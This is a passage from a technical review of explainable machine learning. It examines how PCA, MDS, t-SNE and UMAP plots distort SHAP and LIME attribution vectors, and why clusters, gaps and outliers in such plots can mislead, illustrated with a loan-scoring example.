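| Participants | Five data scientists | Eight data scientists at a commercial bank, one of whom had helped design the tool |
| Length | One hour | About 30 minutes, held remotely |
| Format | Introduction, then hands-on exploration | Tutorial and a worked example, then questions |
| Layout | LAMP, adjusted to emphasise clusters | UMAP |
| Reaction to the projection | Most doubted the layout | Participants found the scatterplot intuitive but wanted more detail about the method |

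The 2022 version does not repeat the finding that most participants were sceptical, but too much changed between the two studies for this to contradict it. The new participants all had experience with visualisation and local explanations, and they were commenting on an example that the researchers presented, so they had less need to work out the positions themselves. The layout was also different, and users could now choose which features counted most when the tool measured similarity.

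Finding a scatterplot intuitive is also different from trusting it, since a plot can be easy to read and still put points in the wrong places. One of the eight experts pointed out that a different projection method could change the outcome of the analysis. This is the clearest example of informed doubt in either version, because it identifies a specific way the plot could mislead. Yuan and colleagues also noticed that participants had questions about the clustering and projection methods, and recommend that such tools be more transparent about these methods.

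The new version gives another reason for caution about gaps in the credit data. Its worked example uses SHAP values from a support vector machine for 1,975 applicants. The clusters were not well separated in the first UMAP plot, and the gaps became clearer only after the user selected features to emphasise. Projecting explanations of these data therefore does not automatically produce clear gaps. The example does not show how the 2020 plot would have looked without its adjustments, because that plot used a different kind of model and a different layout.

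### Reactions to similar tools

Interviews about related tools have produced fewer complaints. *MOUNTAINEER*, from a team that overlaps with SUBPLEX's, reports that three explainability experts found the tool user-friendly and intuitive, and it records no doubts about the layout. However, the tool's scatterplot shows the input data, so their reaction is only weak evidence about projections of explanations.

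The tool displays the explanations as a graph instead of a scatterplot. It sorts the predictions into overlapping ranges according to the model's output and clusters the attribution vectors within each range. Each cluster becomes a circle, and a line joins any two circles that share inputs. Practitioners who advised on the design worried that the settings could greatly change the shape of the graph, so users might mistake the effect of a poor setting for a real difference between explanation methods. Even with a graph, they had much the same concern as the expert who said that changing the projection method could change the analysis.

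Collaris and colleagues, who developed StrategyAtlas, report no scepticism about its projection from the data scientists who used the tool at the insurer Achmea. Their account is short and focuses on what the tool achieved, so the data scientists could have raised doubts that it leaves out.

The same project included a quantitative test of another chart, the contribution-value plot, which shows how one feature's contribution changes with its value. In an online survey of 22 machine-learning professionals and visualisation experts, participants were more accurate and more confident with this plot than with earlier techniques, and they reached insights faster. Measuring accuracy alongside confidence can show when people become more confident without becoming more accurate. Collaris and colleagues describe no comparable test of the StrategyAtlas projection.

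## What do distances and clusters lose in two dimensions?

The mathematics supports much of the scepticism that data scientists expressed about SUBPLEX. A two-dimensional plot cannot preserve all the distances between high-dimensional explanations, and t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to. In their plots, the gaps between clusters, the density of each cluster and the distance of outliers are poor guides to the original vectors, though cluster membership is a better one. Nearly all the evidence concerns projections in general, but much of it should apply to attribution vectors too.

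### Four equally different applicants

Suppose four more applicants each score 550, which is 50 points below average. One lost all 50 points because of income, one because of debt, one because of missed payments and one because of a short credit history. Any two of their attribution vectors are √(50² + 50²) ≈ 71 points apart, so no pair of applicants is more alike than any other.

On a flat page, three points can all be equally far apart if they form an equilateral triangle, but four points cannot. In general, a space with d dimensions holds at most d + 1 equidistant points, as Li and Mossel (2026) note in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*.

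The best compromise, judged by squared error, is a square. If the true distance is 1 and the square has sides of length s, the total error over its four sides and two diagonals is:

4(1 − s)² + 2(1 − √2·s)²

This is smallest when s is about 0.85, which makes the diagonals about 1.21. On the lender's plot, applicants along a side would be 60 points apart and those across a diagonal 85, although all the distances should be 71. A loan officer might conclude that the applicant with heavy debt resembles the one with a low income more than the one with missed payments. But there are three ways to choose which applicants are placed opposite each other, and all three fit equally well.

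Worse errors produce false neighbours and missing neighbours. False neighbours are points that are close in the projection but far apart in the original data. Ana and Carla would be false neighbours if the plot put them side by side. Missing neighbours are points that are close in the original data but far apart in the projection. Ana and Ben would be missing neighbours if the plot put them at opposite edges.

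For some data, every projection method must produce false neighbours. Li and Mossel prove this for points scattered at random over a high-dimensional sphere, where almost certainly no two points are close. They divide the two-dimensional plot into a grid with far fewer boxes than points. At most one point per box can be alone, so most points must share a box with a point that was far away on the sphere.

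Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, study an easier task, in which a plot may distort distances as long as it keeps neighbours close and everything else further away. They represent the data as a network linking neighbours and prove that, for almost all possible networks, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points. If the plot must leave a clear margin between neighbours and non-neighbours, this also holds for typical networks with obvious clusters.

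"Almost all possible networks" may not include the networks that analysts work with. A model that relies mainly on two features produces attribution vectors that lie close to a plane, so a two-dimensional plot of them may lose very little. The loss should be greater when many features matter and different features matter for different people.

### The errors of PCA and MDS

A PCA plot can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it. Points that are far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the data, so PCA can create false neighbours but no missing ones.

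A two-dimensional plot can contain many false neighbours. De Bodt and colleagues used PCA to plot human genomes, and the first two axes captured only 5.8 percent of the variance. One group of people overlapped with others in the plot, although the third axis separated them.

MDS can make errors in both directions. It looks for the positions that minimise a quantity called stress:

Stress = Σ (δᵢⱼ − ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖)²

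Here δᵢⱼ is the original distance between points i and j, yᵢ and yⱼ are their positions on the page, ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ is the distance between those positions, and the sum runs over all pairs. For the four applicants, minimising stress gives the square.

An error of 8 points adds the same amount to the stress whether it affects the 10-point distance between Ana and Ben or the 118-point distance between Ana and Carla. But it would badly distort how similar Ana and Ben look, while barely changing how different Ana and Carla look. MDS is therefore better for showing the broad arrangement than for finding close matches.

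A projection can lose even the broad arrangement of the data when the original distances are all similar, as often happens with high-dimensional vectors. De Bodt and colleagues found that MDS turned Wikipedia paragraphs into a fuzzy cloud and the genomes into a disc of weakly separated populations.

### Why t-SNE's gaps and densities mean so little

t-SNE begins by converting the distances from each point into neighbour probabilities:

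pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the attribution vectors of points i and j, σᵢ sets how far the neighbourhood of point i reaches, and the sum runs over every point k other than i. The probability pⱼ|ᵢ is high if j is among the points closest to i. t-SNE then combines the probabilities from i to j and from j to i:

pᵢⱼ = (pⱼ|ᵢ + pᵢ|ⱼ) / 2n

where n is the number of points. On the page, t-SNE measures similarity with a formula based on Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve that falls away slowly:

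qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This sum runs over all pairs of different points k and l. Finally, t-SNE moves the points to make the page similarities match the original probabilities. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

where P is the full set of pᵢⱼ, Q is the full set of qᵢⱼ, and the sum again runs over all pairs.

These formulas explain why the gaps are unreliable. Suppose σ is 10 points for Ana. Before division by the sum, Ben's term is about 0.6. Carla is 118 points away, and her term is effectively zero. At 60 points it would still be less than a ten-millionth, so either distance gives t-SNE almost the same information about her.

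Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, split the divergence into an attraction that pulls probable neighbours together and a repulsion that pushes all points apart. The repulsion depends only on the points' positions on the page. Two distant clusters barely attract each other, so the gap between them mostly reflects this repulsion and not the original distance. The same applies to how far away Carla appears.

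Cluster density in a t-SNE plot is unreliable because σ adapts to each point. For example, applicants' contributions might differ by about 2 points in one group and by about 20 in a separate group of the same size. t-SNE uses a σ ten times as large for the second group, which cancels the difference, so both groups have the same neighbour probabilities and can look equally dense. A tight cluster therefore does not show that the model treated its members more uniformly.

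The divergence also penalises missing neighbours more than false ones. The term for a pair is large when pᵢⱼ is high and qᵢⱼ is low, as with a missing neighbour. For a false neighbour, pᵢⱼ is close to zero, so the term is nearly zero too.

### What UMAP really optimises

UMAP calculates similarities only between each point and its k nearest neighbours:

μᵢ→ⱼ = exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour, and σᵢ again adapts to each point. All other similarities are zero. UMAP combines the two directions into a single similarity, μᵢⱼ = μᵢ→ⱼ + μⱼ→ᵢ − μᵢ→ⱼμⱼ→ᵢ. On the page, the similarity is νᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ), where the constants a and b set the shape of the curve. Apart from a constant factor, UMAP's stated objective is to minimise:

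−Σ [μᵢⱼ log νᵢⱼ + (1 − μᵢⱼ) log(1 − νᵢⱼ)]

The first term pulls neighbours together, and the second pushes other points apart. For most pairs μᵢⱼ is zero, so the push should have its full weight of 1.

Calculating every push would take too long, so the software pushes each point away from a few others chosen at random. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) show in *On UMAP's true loss function* that this reduces the weight of the push from 1 − μᵢⱼ to about (dᵢ + dⱼ)m / 2n, where dᵢ is the sum of point i's similarities, usually close to log₂ k, and m is the number of random points per pull. With n = 10,000 points, k = 15 neighbours and m = 5 random points, the weight is about 0.002, or one five-hundredth of what the stated objective requires.

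With so little repulsion, a UMAP plot depends mostly on which points are neighbours and little on how similar those neighbours are. When Damrich and Hamprecht inverted the similarities in data on worm cells, so that the closest neighbours had the weakest pull, the plot looked much the same.

They also gave UMAP 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring. The data already had two dimensions and the algorithm started from the correct positions, but it still narrowed the ring nearly to a line. In the worm data, a group of cells that had clear width in a PCA plot also shrank almost to a line. A thin curve in a plot of explanations may therefore represent a broad spread of cases rather than a narrow path from one kind of reasoning to another. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists non-existent trajectories, exaggerated differences between clusters,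 and lost variation in density among the known artefacts of both UMAP and t-SNE.

### Settings and random seeds

The user of t-SNE chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. For point i it is:

exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ|ᵢ ln pⱼ|ᵢ)

If five neighbours are equally probable and the rest have zero probability, the perplexity is 5. t-SNE adjusts each σᵢ until every point has the chosen perplexity. In UMAP, the neighbour count k has a similar role. De Bodt and colleagues compare such settings to the focus of a microscope, because different values bring out different aspects of the data.

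Extreme perplexity values discard nearly all the information in the data. With a perplexity of 1, only the nearest neighbour counts. With a perplexity of n − 1 or more, all the other points are equally probable neighbours, so the probabilities contain no information about the data. Li and Mossel prove that the best possible t-SNE layout of more than three points then puts them all in the same spot. The same is true of equidistant points at any perplexity, so a perfect t-SNE solution would show the four applicants whom MDS would arrange in a square as a single dot.

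t-SNE may not find the best layout. It improves the positions step by step and can stop at a local optimum, where no small change helps. The result depends on the starting positions. If these are random, they depend on the seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. t-SNE can then arrange the same clusters differently when run with different seeds.

*The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) recommends starting t-SNE from a PCA layout, which helps preserve the large-scale arrangement. UMAP's reputation for preserving this arrangement better than t-SNE comes partly from its starting positions. By default, UMAP starts from a layout based on the network of neighbours, and *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* notes that the two methods perform similarly when they start from the same positions. Fixing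 the random seed makes a plot repeatable but does not make it more accurate.

The algorithm may be able to stop at a great many different layouts. Haridas and Murray study data with perfect circular or spherical symmetry, which have no clusters. They construct infinitely many layouts in which the forces on the points balance, and some of these contain clusters. The full result depends on two unproven conjectures, and some of the layouts may be so unstable that the algorithm would rarely stop there. Choosing the run with the lowest divergence is not a reliable safeguard, because they also found cases where a layout with lower divergence showed the clusters less accurately.

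A cluster that appears with many seeds and perplexities is more believable than one that appears once, but some exaggerations appear with every seed and perplexity.

### The proof that t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a t-SNE plot cannot reveal how well separated the original clusters were. For any clustered dataset, they can construct an "impostor" that has exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity, but whose silhouette score (the measure of separation described earlier) is as close to zero as they like. Even a plot with a perfect score of 1 could therefore come from data with hardly any separation.

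The proof adds the same constant, C, to every squared distance. In the formula for pⱼ|ᵢ, this multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels out. Adding a million to the squared distances between Ana, Ben and Carla would put Ana about 1,000 points from Ben and 1,007 from Carla. Carla would go from being about twelve times as far from Ana as Ben is to less than 1 percent farther, but t-SNE would draw the same plot.

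The order of the distances stays the same, so Ben is still Ana's nearest neighbour. The proof therefore gives reason to doubt how strong the clusters in a plot look, but not which points it shows as neighbours.

An exact impostor for n points also needs n − 1 dimensions, so a lender with 10,000 applicants and four features could never have one. Data with many noisy columns come closer, because independent noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues generated two groups of points in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, the distances became nearly equal, but the t-SNE plots hardly changed. This problem is more likely for vectors with a contribution for every pixel than for vectors with four features.

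Ignoring the constant can also help t-SNE find real clusters when the constant comes from noise, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. But a reader can't tell from the plot whether t-SNE has removed noise or magnified a trivial difference.

t-SNE layouts of nearly equidistant data are also unstable. Bergam and colleagues prove that any two layouts t-SNE can produce for a given number of points can come from datasets with almost identical distances. They changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by no more than about 1 percent and got strikingly different plots depending on the change.

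A single extra point can do similar damage. In one test, t-SNE clearly separated two groups totalling 400 points in 2,000 dimensions, but the separation disappeared when the researchers added one point at the mean of the data. In so many dimensions, the mean is closer to most points than they are to one another, so it becomes almost every point's nearest neighbour. The corresponding theorem covers only a perplexity of 1, but the experiments show a similar effect at ordinary settings.

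t-SNE also shows outliers poorly. A point's neighbour probabilities must add up to 1 however isolated it is, so t-SNE always pulls it towards other points. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for large datasets, no finished t-SNE plot can separate one point from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest, or about 3.3 units if that width is less than one unit. In their experiments, the separation rarely exceeded 0.2 times the width.

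They also plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, including 50 cases of fraud. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other records, while t-SNE mixed them in. The plots showed input data rather than explanations, but the formula works the same way on both. t-SNE would have been a poor choice for the SUBPLEX users who went straight to the outlying points.

UMAP has related problems, although the evidence is only experimental. In tests by Bergam and colleagues, it produced similar plots for the real cell data and its impostor, and its plots were unstable when the points were nearly equidistant. It was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single added point, but it tended to put outliers inside clusters, while t-SNE often left them at the edge.

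### Theorems in t-SNE's favour

Li and Mossel review two earlier theorems showing that t-SNE can display real clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger proved in 2019 that well-separated clusters shrink rapidly in the plot during early exaggeration, an opening phase in which t-SNE multiplies the attraction between neighbours. Arora, Hu and Kothari proved in 2018 that if the clusters are also round, they appear apart from one another in the plot at the end of this phase.

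These results are consistent with the impostors. They show that strongly clustered data produce a clustered plot, but the impostors prove that data without strong clusters can produce one too, so a reader cannot infer strong clustering from the plot alone.

The favourable theorems also rest on conditions that rarely hold in practice. They assume that early exaggeration multiplies the attraction by a number that grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, whereas software typically uses 12. They also describe the layout at the end of early exaggeration, but t-SNE then continues without it. Bergam and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues, who found real datasets that have clear clusters but do not meet the theorems' conditions, and t-SNE fails to show those clusters properly.

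Li and Mossel examine a case where both kinds of theorem should apply. They take random points on a high-dimensional sphere and remove a thin band around the middle, which leaves two caps. The favourable theorems suggest that t-SNE will separate the caps. But all the points are nearly equidistant, so with a fixed σ the best layout squeezes them into a tiny area. Their simulations mostly suggest a compromise, in which the plot separates the caps but puts points within each cap next to false neighbours. The simulations had far fewer dimensions than the theorems assume, so they are not conclusive. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) still describes the theory of such methods as poorly understood.

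### The elephant dispute

Biologists routinely use t-SNE and UMAP to plot the gene activity of thousands of cells, and have argued about what this means in practice. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, call the plots "counter-productive" even for exploring data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after projection, and found an average mismatch above 0.7 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. A cell with a score of 0.7 keeps about 14 of its 30 neighbours. The plots also poorly preserved which cell types were most alike.

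In data on mouse embryos, Chari and Pachter found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight roughly equidistant cells. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but UMAP scattered both kinds across the plot in the same way.

In their best-known demonstration, they trained a neural network to arrange the cells in the outline of an elephant. They scored the resulting plot on how well it preserved the distances between cell types and the variation within them. The plot did at least as well as t-SNE and UMAP.

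Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores but objected that both measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They checked neighbours instead. In the t-SNE and UMAP plots, a cell's neighbours were of its own type more than 90 percent of the time, compared with less than 62 percent for PCA and the elephant. t-SNE and UMAP kept between 15 and 40 percent of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA and the elephant kept less than 5 percent.

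Most of the cell-type labels came from clustering the same data, which could have favoured methods that draw clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on simulated cells whose true types they knew, and got the same result. Their argument about the elephant is the stronger one, since a t-SNE plot is not an arbitrary shape.

Lause and colleagues' evidence on separation is less convincing. Cell types had much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data, which they take as a sign that the original distances are too noisy to be worth preserving. But the scores would also rise if the plots exaggerated the separation between cell types, and a higher score does not always mean more accurate groups, as in the tumour data of Schulz and colleagues.

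Lause and colleagues agree with the other side that the plots distort distances, that they shouldn't be used for further calculations, and that researchers should check any finding in the original data. Both sets of measurements also show that the plots lose most of a cell's exact neighbours. The two sides still disagree about whether a plot is useful for forming hypotheses if it places a cell in the right neighbourhood but among the wrong neighbours.

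A loan officer could use a two-dimensional plot of attributions to guess that Ana belongs with people who lost points for missed payments, then check that guess against their attribution vectors. Distances on the plot would not establish that Ben is her closest match, or that Carla's group is twice as different from Ana's as some other group is.

The table sets out how far each type of plot supports the things people commonly try to read from it.

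| Reading | PCA | MDS | t-SNE and UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby points are close matches | Weak: the points may differ in a direction the plot omits | Weak: small distances can have large relative errors | Partial: usually the right neighbourhood, often the wrong neighbours |
| Points in one cluster belong together | Partial: clear separation is real, but separate groups can overlap | Partial: groups blur when all distances are similar | Fairly good when clusters are well separated, but clusters can also be artefacts |
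| Wider gaps mean greater differences | Partial: the true distance is at least as large as the one shown | Fairly good, unless all distances are similar | No |
| Denser areas contain more similar cases | Weak: overlap can make an area look dense | Partial | No |
| Isolated points are outliers, and others are not | Partial: isolated points are real outliers, but some outliers stay hidden | Partial | No: outliers can join a cluster |

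## What further doubts come from the explanations themselves?

A projection that preserved every distance could still mislead, because the attribution vectors it plots may misdescribe the model. The vectors also change with the explanation method, the random sample and the baseline. Even accurate vectors can form clusters for uninteresting reasons. Most of the evidence comes from studies of the vectors rather than of plots, so its implications for plots are partly inferred.

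### Vectors that misdescribe the model

Researchers can test an explanation method on a model simple enough for them to work out the contributions themselves. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME and SHAP this way on logistic regression and other models. Both methods matched the known contributions well for some inputs and hardly at all for others, even within one model and dataset. The good and bad explanations would look alike on a scatterplot.

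Shapley values can mislead even when they are calculated exactly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs models in which a feature irrelevant to a prediction gets credit for it while a relevant feature gets none. These examples prove that such errors are possible but don't show how common they are.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods, such as SHAP, in which the contributions add up to the model's output and the explanation for the sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Under the theorem's assumptions, using these contributions to infer how the model would respond to a changed input is no more reliable than guessing.

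Suppose a loan officer finds a cluster of applicants who lost points for missed payments, and tells them that one fewer missed payment would raise their scores. This is correct for the lender's linear model. But another model might deduct 75 points for the first missed payment and nothing for later ones. Missed payments would still make a large negative contribution to the score of someone with four, but reducing the number to three would not raise it.

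### Methods that disagree

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four benchmarks. They found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people often treat as interchangeable. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

An audit of credit-risk models, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features across the dataset, but the rank correlation for those eight was only 0.43. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, came eleventh under SHAP. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that LIME and two ways of computing SHAP values sometimes disagree even on whether a feature pushes a prediction up or down.

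Disagreement between methods does not prove that one of them is wrong, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that it is informative only if the methods measure the same thing. Gradient methods, for example, measure how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. In the lender's model, another missed payment lowers the score by 25 points for any applicant, so they all have the same gradient vector, (+2, −3, −25, +5). A projection of gradients would put all ten thousand applicants in one spot, while a projection of SHAP values would spread them out. Both plots would be correct because they show different quantities.

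Two versions of Shapley values can also differ. To calculate one feature's contribution, the software must hide other features, and *GRANITE* (2026) identifies the way it hides them as a source of disagreement. Suppose people with long credit histories tend to have high incomes. One version replaces a hidden income with values from the whole population. The other uses values from people with similar credit histories, so it attributes part of the effect of a high income to a long credit history. The two versions disagree even though the features do not interact in the model.

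Changing the explanation method can also change the clusters. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) used attributions to cluster trained models instead of people. The groupings from LIME and SHAP matched for 72 percent of the models.

### Noise from sampling and retraining

Most software estimates Shapley values from a random sample. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same models and inputs to measure how much the estimates vary. Each run filled in hidden features from a new sample of 100 rows. For one type of neural network on a large credit dataset, the top feature differed in 43 percent of comparisons between runs. Results were steadier on two small datasets, where the usual top feature ranked first about 96 percent of the time.

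Projections use distances rather than rankings, and the distances varied less than the rankings did. In the same credit data, the Euclidean distance between runs almost never exceeded a reference level based on randomly generated vectors. Rankings can change when the vector barely moves, because two contributions may be nearly equal. If income lowers an applicant's score by 20 points and debt lowers it by 19 in one run, and the next run reverses them, the vector moves by only 1.4 points. The applicant's position in the projection might stay the same while the tool lists a different main reason.

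However, the reference level was lenient. Even a small movement in a crowded part of the plot could change a point's nearest neighbours, which t-SNE and UMAP depend on.

The exact values in the kidney-disease embedding have no sampling noise. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that sampling would have taken almost two days of computing time. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, used 60 random samples for each Shapley value in their 129-feature engine study.

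Retraining the model adds variation even when the explanations are exact. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that across 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds, the order of importance was unstable for 23 percent of feature pairs. If two features carry much the same information, a model can rely on either, so retraining could move people between apparent subgroups. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP values can differ even between models that make the same predictions.

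One remedy is to average the vectors over many models. Lin and Fukuyama did this in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, training models on repeated random splits of the data. The average is steadier, but it does not describe any single model.

### The choice of baseline

SHAP contributions are differences from a baseline, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral one. The lender has so far compared people with the average applicant. It could instead compare them with the average approved applicant, who might have an income of 52, debt of 25 percent, no missed payments and 12 years of credit history. That person would score 674.

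| Contribution | Ana, against average applicant | Ana, against approved applicant | Carla, against average applicant | Carla, against approved applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +20 | −4 | −30 | −54 |
| Debt | −15 | −30 | −45 | −60 |
| Missed payments | −75 | −100 | +25 | 0 |
| Credit history | −10 | −20 | −30 | −40 |
| Total | −80 | −154 | −80 | −154 |

Ana's income changes from an advantage to a slight disadvantage. But everyone's vector shifts by the same amount, so Ana and Carla are still 118 points apart and a plot based on Euclidean distance would look the same. The cosine distance between them, which can range from 0 to 2, falls from 1.28 with the first baseline to 0.71 with the second, which means their reasons change from somewhat opposed to somewhat alike.

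A new baseline shifts all applicants equally because each feature in this model has a separate effect. If features interact, a new baseline can shift applicants by different amounts and rearrange even a Euclidean plot.

A baseline drawn from the whole dataset also lets distant cases affect a vector. *VARSHAP* (2025) changed how the outcome depended on the features in one group of simulated patients, then trained new models. For a patient far from that group, the SHAP contribution of one feature changed from positive to negative, while LIME's results were more consistent. A comparison with the whole population should change when predictions for that population change, though the paper calls this a flaw in SHAP. But a reader may wrongly think the vector describes only how the model treats similar patients.

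Using a fixed summary of the data as the baseline makes the results more repeatable, but not necessarily more representative. When Hwang and colleagues replaced random rows with the centres of K-means clusters, repeated runs agreed much better with one another. But on the large credit dataset, the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than the reference level in 78 to 90 percent of comparisons.

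### What counts as similar

Attribution vectors do have a clear advantage over raw data, because all their entries are in the same units. Ana's and Ben's incomes differ by 4 if the lender records them in thousands and by 4,000 if it does not. The choice of unit could make income outweigh every other feature in a plot of raw data, but it does not change Ana's and Ben's income contributions, which are +20 and +12 points.

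*Explainable Mortality Prediction for Liver Transplant Candidates with Hepatocellular Carcinoma* cites this advantage as a reason to cluster patients by their SHAP values, along with the extra weight that contributions give to important features.

These are good reasons to prefer distances between contributions to distances between raw features, provided the contributions are sound. But analysts still have to choose the unit for the model's output. A classifier's output may be expressed as a probability or as the logarithm of its odds (log-odds). Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50 percent to 62 percent, but raises one of 98 percent only to 98.8 percent. Two patients can therefore be far apart in one unit and close together in the other.

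An analyst can also lose the advantage by standardising the vectors, or rescaling every column to the same spread. A feature that changes scores by a point or two would then count as much as one that changes them by 75.

Many small contributions can hide a few important ones even when all are measured in the same unit. In a noise test, Chan and colleagues added columns of random values between 0 and 0.5, and K-means could not find two groups of cases until they applied PCA first.

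Suppose the groups differed by 0.5 on each of the two real features. This would add 0.5 to the squared distance between cases from different groups. A thousand noise columns would add about 42 to the squared distance between any two cases, and that amount would typically vary by about 1.6 from pair to pair, about three times the real difference. PCA helps because the real difference lies in one direction, while the noise is spread over a thousand directions.

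Chan and colleagues added the noise after LIME had produced the vectors, so the test shows how noise affects clustering, but not how much noise LIME creates. If an explanation method gave unused features contributions close to zero, the damage would be much smaller. PCA might also fail to preserve a small group, because a few people add little to the overall variance.

### Comparing explanations of images

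SpRAy groups images by which parts influenced the model. Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, object that this ignores what those parts contain. A ruler and an unusual patch of skin could end up in the same cluster because both are at the bottom of their images.

Their alternative, GEBI, clusters the attribution maps and the images together. They compared several approaches on photographs of skin lesions, using the same random seed and four clusters each time. To compress the data, they either shrank the pictures or used Isomap, a reduction method that measures distances along chains of neighbours.

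| Data clustered | Compression | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | Shrinking | Two main clusters, plus clusters of 14 and 4 images |
| Images | Shrinking | One main cluster, plus clusters of 10 and 1; the fourth was empty |
| Attribution maps | Isomap | Four clusters of similar size, with black-framed images in all of them |
| Images | Isomap | Clusters based mostly on colour |
| Both | Isomap | One cluster mostly of black-framed images, and another mostly of light lesions, often with rulers |

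The combined clusters led the researchers to suspect that frames and rulers were affecting the predictions. They tested this by adding each to other images. With black frames added, the model classified 228 of 884 benign lesions as malignant, up from 31. Rulers changed predictions by only about one or two percentage points on average, about as much as red circles, which do not occur in the original data. A feature that the images in a cluster visibly share may therefore have little influence on the model.

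Grouping by position can also separate images that belong together. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits with 98 percent accuracy. In a UMAP plot of its SHAP values, only 5, 7, 8 and 9 formed their own clusters, while the other digits merged. The network can recognise a stroke wherever it appears, but SHAP assigns values to individual pixels, so moving the stroke changes the vector of SHAP values. Someone who saw only the plot might wrongly conclude that the network confuses the merged digits.

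### Four clusters from two features

Suppose the lender adopts a simpler model with two yes-or-no features. Everyone starts with 600 points, home ownership adds 30, and a missed payment in the past year subtracts 50. Half the applicants own a home, and half of the owners and half of the non-owners have missed a payment. The average score is 590.

| Owns a home | Missed a payment | Attribution vector | Score |
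|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | (+15, +25) | 630 |
| No | No | (−15, +25) | 600 |
| Yes | Yes | (+15, −25) | 580 |
| No | Yes | (−15, −25) | 550 |

There are only four possible vectors, so even ten thousand applicants would form four perfectly separated clusters, which a two-dimensional plot could show without distortion. People in the same cluster could still differ in age, income, occupation and everything else the model ignores.

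The clusters would accurately describe the model, but they are the four combinations of answers to two questions, not four natural types of applicant.

More complicated models can produce similar patterns. Lin and Fukuyama found that a decision tree produced clumps in the Alzheimer's data, one for each end point of the tree. Such clumps also appeared in their simulated data and their images of digits.

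The explanation method can add divisions of its own. *SLISEMAP* (2022) notes that LIME normally sorts continuous features into bins. If one bin ends at an income of 40, applicants with incomes of 39 and 41 could receive quite different contributions, even though the lender's original model gives them scores only 4 points apart.

Clusters can appear even when models have nothing real to learn. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* tested this by shuffling the labels in the training data. Its clustering procedure still found two groups of models on average.

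### When the plot redraws the score

Because SHAP contributions add up to the prediction minus the base value, a vector of them already contains the predicted score. If two predictions differ by D, their vectors must be at least D / √M apart, where M is the number of features. With four features, the vectors of applicants who score 700 and 500 must be at least 100 points apart, whatever the reasons for those scores. A gap between approved and rejected applicants may therefore reflect only the difference in their scores.

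This effect probably contributed to the smooth rise in risk across the kidney-disease embedding. In the engine study by Cohen and colleagues, a UMAP plot of Shapley values almost perfectly separated the engines that the model predicted to be healthy from the rest.

The same effect can bias comparisons between explanation methods. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) judged clusters by how much of the variation in the model's output they explained. In a similar test, *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) found that LIME produced worse clusters than Shapley-based methods. But this kind of test favours Shapley values, because they must add up to the model's output while LIME's coefficients need not, so it does not establish which method better groups people by the reasons for their predictions.

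However, a plot of SHAP values can show more than the score. It could separate Ana from Carla even though they have the same score. Limiting a plot to people with similar scores would make such differences easier to see.

In a real example, Schulte-Althoff, Krappen and colleagues (2026) clustered the SHAP values of hospital patients at risk of falling, without relying on a two-dimensional plot (*Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records*). Among 9,139 patients whom the model had flagged, the proportion who fell ranged from 12.5 to 45 percent across nine clusters. When they clustered the patients' records directly, the gap between the highest and lowest rates was only 7 to 11 percentage points.

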